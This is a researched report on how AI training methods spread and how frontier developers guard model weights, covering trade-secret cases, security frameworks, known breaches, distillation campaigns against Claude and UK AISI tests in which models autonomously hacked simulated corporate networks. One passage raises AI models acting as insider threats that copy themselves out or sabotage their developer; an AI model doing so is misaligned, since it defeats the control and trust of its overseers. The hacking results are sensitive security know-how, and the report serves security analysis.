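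Researchers had already published much of the rest. In 2022, Google researchers showed that large models solve more problems when they write out the steps first. The same year, a group from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own worked solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. In 2023, OpenAI published a study on scoring each step of a mathematical solution, along with 800,000 human judgements of such steps. In February 2024, DeepSeek published its own reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

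An RL algorithm has to know whether an attempt went better than expected. The usual method at the time trained a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the score. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and treats the group's average score as the expectation. If attempt i scores rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where sd is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs problems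 of the right difficulty, but it saves the cost of the second network.

DeepSeek had this algorithm seven months before o1 appeared, but it still had to find out what to reward. According to its paper on R1, it tried scoring each step, as OpenAI had done in 2023, but steps were hard to define and check, and the model could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek also tried searching through possible continuations of the text, as game-playing programs do with moves, but there were far too many to search. It succeeded by rewarding correct final answers and properly formatted traces. DeepSeek mostly had to rediscover that this simpler approach was enough, given a strong base model.

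The 130 days between the two releases are only a rough guide to how long rediscovery takes. DeepSeek may have started before September, since the press had reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project in November 2023. If OpenAI's accusation is right, distillation saved DeepSeek some of the work. But other companies moved just as quickly. Alibaba released a preview of its QwQ reasoning model in November 2024, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the method behind its Kimi k1.5 model on the same day that DeepSeek released R1.

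Knowing that a method works helps a developer a great deal. A company with five untested ideas, only one of them good, would need three expensive trials on average to find the good one. If an announcement pointed to the right idea, the company would need only one.

Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training (everything after pre-training) at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, visited most of China's leading developers in 2026. He told Grace Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that they were fast followers who, once they had seen a model like o1, knew what theirs should look like and concentrated on making it better and cheaper. Publicity staff sat in on the meetings, so Lambert probably heard a flattering version, although developers have little reason to boast of being followers.

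### What papers and open weights pass on

The release of R1 then spread the method further. Within a week, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect with a small model and a simple number game, using about $30 of computing. An experiment this cheap lets a researcher check a published idea before spending more on it, though it cannot produce a competitive product.

Other developers can also learn how a model is built from an open-weight release, because the files that come with the weights describe the architecture and anyone can test how well the model runs. The files do not contain the training data or a record of failed experiments. The architecture of Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely followed that of DeepSeek's V3.

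Published methods do not always work for other developers. DeepSeek had just released its V4 model when Lambert visited China, and some developers told him that its design seemed more complicated than necessary. They test DeepSeek's ideas and sometimes find that one doesn't improve their own model. In Lambert's view, developers design a model around their own chips, training data and plans for serving customers, so a choice that suits DeepSeek may not suit Moonshot. Even a developer that reads every paper therefore still has to run many of the experiments itself.

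### Whether frontier developers publish less

American frontier developers became more secretive about their methods. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

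Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, is a rough measure of openness about training methods. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The decline only partly reflects less disclosure about training methods, because the index changed its questions and its mix of companies between editions, and it also covers topics such as labour practices and the effects of models on society.

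DeepSeek, by contrast, published detailed papers. American developers' restraint in publishing therefore slows the spread of methods less than it would if all developers held back. It also leaves American academics and small companies more dependent on Chinese work. Lambert said that American start-ups building open-weight models wanted to collaborate with Chinese developers because those developers had the best open-weight models.

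### The argument for guarding methods as closely as weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this openness was a serious mistake. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of important defence projects.

He argued that methods needed protection sooner than weights did. A thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have a model that was soon obsolete. The weights that really mattered would be those of the first AGI, which he thought might arrive by 2027. But companies were already developing the methods for building it, so a rival who stole those methods in 2024 could still use them years later.

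He also estimated that better algorithms made computing power about three times as effective each year (half an order of magnitude). At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need ten times as much computing power to get the same result, while one 130 days behind would need only about 1.5 times as much. Progress is less even than these figures suggest, however. Before developers knew how to train reasoning models, using 50% more computing power with the old methods would not have produced o1.

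There is some evidence that people steal methods. Toner told the Senate that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company developed its technology. The New York Times, which first reported the breach, said the attacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Toner also described a spring 2026 attack on Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. The hackers took four terabytes of data, much of it probably usable for training.

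In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room. They alleged that he hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). A judge kept him in custody after prosecutors cited his wealth and ties to Saudi Arabia (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). The charges do not establish that he worked for a government, but if they are true, he expected to learn something valuable from conversation alone.

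The main objection to Aschenbrenner is that secrecy gives a developer little extra time if competent rivals can rediscover a method within months. Toner warned the senators not to assume that Chinese advances rest only on theft, because China's AI scientists are "genuinely innovative". R1 supports this objection less strongly than it first appears, because OpenAI had announced the central idea and DeepSeek could build on years of open research. If OpenAI had kept o1 entirely to itself, rivals would have found it harder to follow, but OpenAI would have earned nothing from customers for it.

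### Researchers who change employers

A study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, examined the careers of more than 200 researchers who contributed to five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek relied mainly on people trained in America. It is weaker evidence on whether the company obtained particular secrets, because one well-placed recruit could bring an important one. But the American experience in the study was largely academic, and probably gave researchers less access to such secrets than working at OpenAI would have.

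In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited heavily for a new "superintelligence" group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a senior Meta executive disputed that such offers were common. Meta hired Trapit Bansal, who had helped create OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 paper was already public, so Meta did not need to hire him to find out that reinforcement learning on reasoning traces worked. It was presumably paying for knowledge that papers leave out, including his experience of making the method work at OpenAI's scale.

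In January 2026, OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left and co-founded a rival start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Researchers can therefore take what they know to a competitor and return with what they learned there in little more than a year.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also estimated that 80 percent of the people Anthropic had hired were still there two years later, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. Keeping staff happy helps a company keep its methods from reaching competitors without placing restrictions on employees.

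California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so an employer there generally cannot stop a researcher from joining a competitor. Many other American states let a company argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California's courts reject this argument because accepting it would in effect impose a non-compete. A former employer there has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret improperly. British law gives employers more power to restrict such moves, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers in London from working for competitors for up to a year.

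### Where the law draws the line

Researchers may take their general skill and experience to a new job, but not confidential files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, broke this rule when he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The trial evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The files did not include the weights of a frontier model.

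While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, then founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told investors he could copy and adapt Google's technology. In December 2023, shortly before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The legal news service MLex quoted Chhabria as concluding that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

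On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Each theft conviction carried a maximum of ten years. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Beijing investment firm) and three related entities. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in them or their debt. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists all five. Ding was appealing by the time of the sanctions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

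The case shows how much an insider can take, but it is poor evidence that such thefts close the capability gap. Toner noted that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, which are overwhelmingly run by one Taiwanese company. Zhisuan would also have needed money, chips and a capable team.

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. xAI said in its complaint that he resigned three days after selling about $7 million of his xAI shares, and that he admitted the theft in writing with a lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing. In September, a court barred him from working for OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of any confidential material he held, and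 OpenAI withdrew its job offer. He also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The suit against him was still pending in June 2026.

xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing out that eight of its staff had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI tried again, focusing on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in RL and wanted to learn what he knew. In June, Lin dismissed the suit for good. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that questions about previous work are routine in interviews, and that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked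 them.

A stronger complaint would have faced another difficulty because, as Sarah Tishler, who wrote the Beck Reed Riden analysis, points out, an outsider can rarely tell whether a stolen file influenced a finished model. Courts sometimes infer theft from speed. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a company showed impressive technology ten weeks after an employee left its rival, and the judge accepted an expert's opinion that nobody could have developed it independently so quickly. That inference is risky in AI because a court could mistake a competent follower for a thief. DeepSeek, for example, previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks after o1-preview.

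### What the remedies would cost

Compartmentalisation means that colleagues learn less from one another. Lambert said that a researcher trying to improve a language model must absorb an enormous amount of context to find the bottleneck, and that people without it tend to produce clever work that does not make the model better. He was describing how people divide their attention, but a rule that kept them from seeing one another's results would create the same problem. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop states would greatly slow research on both safety and capabilities. A company might accept that for a few crucial methods, but applying such security to every training recipe could delay its work by more time than rivals would gain from the leaks.

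Background checks at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who began copying files about three years after joining Google. Monitoring him on the job would have had a better chance. Toner said state employment laws may discourage intensive vetting and monitoring, and asked Congress to consider clarifying them.

She also warned that such measures must not become a campaign against immigrants. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. A policy that treated them all as suspects would put off many researchers American developers depend on, and some would take their knowledge to competitors abroad.

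Earlier prosecutions give researchers with ties to China reason to worry. In 2021, in the first trial of a crackdown on such academics, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a former University of Tennessee researcher, of fraud charges arising from his work in China. The judge found that Hu had been caught up in confusing rules and had made no definite attempt to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). Vetting can avoid some of this harm if it depends on a person's access and conduct rather than their nationality.

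Limits on publication are easier to introduce, since a company only has to stop releasing papers. Much of the harm falls on outside researchers, who can no longer check a result or build on it. Secrecy also benefits the company less once another developer publishes the same idea. Briefly delaying publication of a method that gives a real advantage is easier to defend than general secrecy, particularly if the company expects rivals to catch up within months.

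Developers can disclose risks while keeping their methods secret. Toner listed information that governments or the public should have, such as test results, the goals that developers train their models to pursue, and how far AI has automated AI research. She found little overlap between that list and companies' valuable trade secrets.

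## How developers' security compared with the recommendations, 2023–2026

Security teams have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since doing so would help attackers. Outsiders therefore have to judge frontier developers mostly by what the companies choose to publish. This section compares Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised the White House in July 2023 that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights. xAI, which launched that month, joined them in a similar promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

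### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published more about its defences than the other four. It groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third level, ASL-3. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological and other weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed the extra protection, though it had not established that it did.

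Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company added. Several match the advice of 2022 and 2023. To access the weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. Company laptops block unapproved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews.

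The most experimental control is a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, as RAND had suggested. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected that they would later become tight enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot compare them with RAND's.

In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that its policy anticipated. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not name the auditors or publish their findings.

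In 2023 Anthropic promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures once RAND's report came out. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, complained that RAND had since published its report but the list had never appeared. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes gives non-binding plans instead. These included an insider threat programme, research tools that do not expose the weights, decoy weight files, and sweeps of offices for listening devices.

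### The attackers ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most of the company's employees, as well as broad, untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover attacks by a state that specifically targets the company, or by roughly ten other groups with similar resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

On 14 May 2025, days before it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic also excluded from the standard's scope any insider who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the company's reasons. The danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was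 more likely to result from a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, than from theft. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk.

The second reason is weak because a single thief can post the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA, and then anyone can use them. The exclusion also makes ASL-3 less demanding than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

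*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, another LessWrong post, argued that Anthropic's promise of strong protection against corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic rents computers from large cloud companies, whose staff control the machines that its models run on.

Anthropic requires these partners to adopt equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. Classing the partners' staff among the insiders whom the standard excludes would stretch the word to people who do not work for Anthropic and widen the gap in the standard further. A theft ordered by Google's or Amazon's management seems unlikely, since both companies have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. It is easier to imagine one administrator at a cloud company secretly working for a foreign state.

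### Commitments that became recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

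The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and to fund research on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, and for models that could dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI itself.

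Some of Anthropic's promises are conditional. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are well protected, it promises to match their protections or delay development.

A reader raised this dilemma with Ladish and Heim in 2022, warning that careful developers would lose time to careless ones. Anthropic's answer is candid, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little. But outsiders could check the old commitment more easily than the new one, which depends on Anthropic's own judgement of how far ahead it is.

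In October 2024, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to protect models at ASL-2, the level below ASL-3, against distillation attacks. It reasoned that those models were not yet capable enough to be dangerous.

Anthropic's current goals are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, revised on 19 October 2026. One project tests how the company's research would work under extreme security, including on networks with no outside connection. In early 2023, Karnofsky had asked companies to try unusual setups like these. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the project's deadline from that month to September and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and run work on them to measure how much productivity would fall, but it had put off most of the matching physical security. It planned to serve some models from isolated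 environments in the near future.

Anthropic expects to complete "a strong majority" of a separate list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. In that case, some of the improvements would come after the models that most need them.

### What the other four promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for layered defences, restricted access and independent security audits for any model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had worked out what protection would be enough.

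OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had therefore scaled up its security controls and safeguard testing.

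OpenAI said in 2024 that access to the weights of its research models needed approval from more than one person, and that it restricted the traffic that could leave its research systems. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had since added fingerprint scans at some offices, kept some of its technology on offline computers, and limited which employees could discuss new projects.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale for its security recommendations. The September 2025 version recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The recommendations were for the whole field, and Google DeepMind noted that some protections achieve much less if only one developer adopts them.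 SL2 is a modest standard for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since it is not designed to stop insiders or organised criminals.

Meta published the weights of its leading models for most of this period, so theft mattered less to it. In February 2025 it promised that if a model posed critical risks, it would limit access to a small number of experts and protect the model against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition would let Meta decide that adequate security cost too much. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised enough security to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its models.

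The table compares the main early recommendations with what the five companies have made public.

| Measure | What developers say | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | Anthropic and OpenAI require a second approval for access to weights | Auditors reviewed Anthropic's initial design, but their findings are private |
| Few people with access | Anthropic and OpenAI let permissions expire. None of the five publishes how many people have access | Nothing |
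| Insider programme | All five promised safeguards. Anthropic's standard excludes insiders with access to the weights | Google took more than a year to catch Linwei Ding copying its files |
| Outside testing | Anthropic hires skilled testers to attack its systems. OpenAI's framework calls for independent audits | Several companies hold general security certificates, but keep test reports private |
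| Hardened hardware | OpenAI called in 2024 for AI chips that decrypt weights only internally. Anthropic co-wrote a design for confidential computing in 2025. Google makes its own AI chips and security chips | No public evidence that any of the five protects its main models with confidential computing |
| Cooperation with governments | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let government institutes test models. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024 | The tests measure what models can do, not how well the company guards them |

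The companies have most visibly adopted the easier measures. A second approval takes a colleague a few minutes, whereas limiting access to 50 people, as RAND suggested, would change how a research department works. No company has published a number that would show whether it has done so.

### What outsiders have concluded

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO 27001 certificates. General certificates like this show that a company has a working security programme, but not whether a particular kind of attacker could steal its weights. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, not how well its defences work. Outside experts may also review the company's Risk Reports. The first, from February 2026, has a section on Anthropic's notable security controls.

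The grading most relevant to weights is a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about each commitment. The average score for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure how much outsiders can verify, so a company with excellent but secret defences would also score zero. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave no company a grade above C+ in its December 2025 index, but the index covers safety in general.

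The public has only expert guesses about how secure companies actually are. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have some SL4 measures, and that some developers were far behind. Thiergart co-leads a group working on stronger protection and based the estimate on her own contacts with companies. She mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, a practice RAND had ruled out even at SL2.

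*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If both estimates are right, developers improved a little in a year but still could not withstand a serious attack by a state. Both estimates are informed opinions rather than audits, and a single weak system could put a company well below the level its policies imply.

Most experts in the GovAI survey wanted security to eventually match that of intelligence agencies. The SL5 Task Force, led by Thiergart and Phil Reiner, is trying to make this possible. Reiner also runs the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force had about 40 members from across the industry in May 2025, and wanted American developers to be able to adopt SL5 within three years.

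Thiergart thought copying government practice would not work because security clearances take too long, many of the most important technical staff are not American citizens, and strict compartmentalisation would slow research too much. She also doubted that engineers would move to the desert to work beside a guarded data centre. Instead, she wanted developers to make their systems radically simpler, because each extra component gives an attacker another way in. She also wanted each company to treat its own AI models as possible insider threats, which could try to copy themselves out of its systems or sabotage it. Nobody knew whether a company could still serve customers at SL5.

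She judged the whole effort to be about three years late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise any company that may need the highest security levels to start planning the slow parts now, such as buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people considering work in this area, reports that the task force has been developing prototypes and turning SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. The guide adds that developers' security teams want stronger protection but try not to slow the company down.

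### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, but it does not set a minimum level of protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

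New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits could do the most to protect weights if auditors examine the defences as well as the paperwork.

In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested defining a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, so that it would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

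The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories choose which attackers they will defend against, but they must include insiders, and outsiders without state backing. They must also encrypt the weights, keep a register of where they are stored, and get independent security reviews. They must report a serious breach, including the loss of weights, within five days of learning of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

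### Known breaches

By December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer's own systems had been publicly documented. The table lists the main incidents that did become public.

| When | Company | What happened | What the outsiders or staff got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Linwei Ding copied confidential files | Designs for chips and data-centre software |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker got into an internal discussion forum | Conversations about the company's technology |
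| March 2023 | Meta | Someone posted LLaMA, which Meta had sent to outside researchers | Complete weights |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A customer's employee leaked an older model | Weights, in compressed form |
| Spring 2025 | xAI | An employee left an access key on a public website for about two months | Possible use of private models |
| July 2025 | xAI | Xuechen Li allegedly copied secrets before leaving, which he denies | Allegedly, information about Grok |
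| November 2025 | OpenAI | Hackers broke into a supplier of web analytics | Names and email addresses of some API customers |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The company accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool | Code, but no weights |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | An unauthorised group used a contractor's access | Use of the restricted Mythos Preview model |
| Spring 2026 | Mercor, a data supplier | Hackers took four terabytes of files | Probably training data for several developers |

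Both leaks of complete weights came from copies that the developer had deliberately given to outsiders. Several other incidents came through contractors and suppliers, which suggests that a company's partners may be easier to attack than the company itself.

The April 2026 incident was probably the most serious recent one at Anthropic, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking, but the group gained access on the day of the limited release. Anthropic could cut off this access, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the weights, but until then the group could collect the model's outputs.

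### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the company learns of the theft only if its logs record the copying and someone notices. A foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to use the stolen model in secret.

Even a company that discovers a breach may not disclose it publicly. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the forum intrusion but decided not to tell the public or the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a government. The public learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024.

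How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a theft has happened, and that a theft would have had only a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now. After hearing of none, that person should lower the estimate to

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26 percent

If a theft had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, the estimate would fall to about 4 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why the absence of reported thefts is good evidence against a public leak like LLaMA's and poor evidence against secret copying by a state.

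### A cheap attacker on a hardened network

RAND defined its security levels partly by attackers' budgets, which assumes that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. AI models that can hack make those budgets harder to interpret.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

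AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

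Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate office, administration and research sections, and most of the usual protections. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no password for it. Its task was to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal. They formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and wrote or repaired their own tools.

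Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The simulated network had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to alerts. AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. An incorrectly set up router also let the models appear to be inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies. However, AISI thought the models could do better with larger budgets,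 better supporting software or a human guide.

The security company Irregular ran a separate test on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, which suggests that they still have limits.

At $168 per run, RAND's amateur budget of $1,000 would pay for five runs, and the $10,000 budget of an SL2 attacker would pay for 59. If a better-defended company stopped 90 percent of runs and each run were independent, the amateur would have a 41 percent chance of getting in at least once, and the SL2 attacker would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one run may stop them all, and an alert company would notice repeated attacks. Still, budgets that once covered one person's work for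 days or weeks can now pay for many runs by a skilled attacker.

For now, an ordinary criminal would have to get past the safeguards that AISI disabled, or use an open-weight model that lacks effective ones. Open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. They could also be far cheaper. One long test cost about $85 on Claude Opus and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If the same delay applied to Zero Energy, then by about mid-2027 anyone could download a model capable of solving it. Someone who stole a leading model's weights would have that ability sooner.

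None of this shows that a frontier model's weights can be stolen for $168, because the models did not have to move a terabyte of data past an output limit, enter a building or recruit an employee. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Controls that rely on physical limits, such as isolated networks and narrow connections, should hold up better than controls that rely on attackers lacking skill.

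The test does weaken security commitments that cover only attackers without state backing. Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups from ASL-3 because they could build new attacks from previously unknown flaws, an ability it could treat as rare in 2025. As models gain this ability, more of the criminals and corporate spies that ASL-3 covers will be able to attack like the groups it excludes.

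## The large distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

The Chinese companies that American developers accused of distillation in 2026 could send requests to Claude, GPT or Gemini through accounts, as ordinary customers do, and keep the answers, without having to break into a network. Between February and November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the American government described campaigns of this kind. The largest involved more than a hundred million requests.

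### February: 16 million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude to improve their own models. It reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

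Anthropic said the companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Moonshot was also interested in data analysis and images. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a checklist, which would supply scores for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

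For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's campaign involved 16 times that many exchanges, and DeepSeek's campaign involved less than a fifth as many. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value, since Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement in mathematics from 1,000 well-chosen examples.

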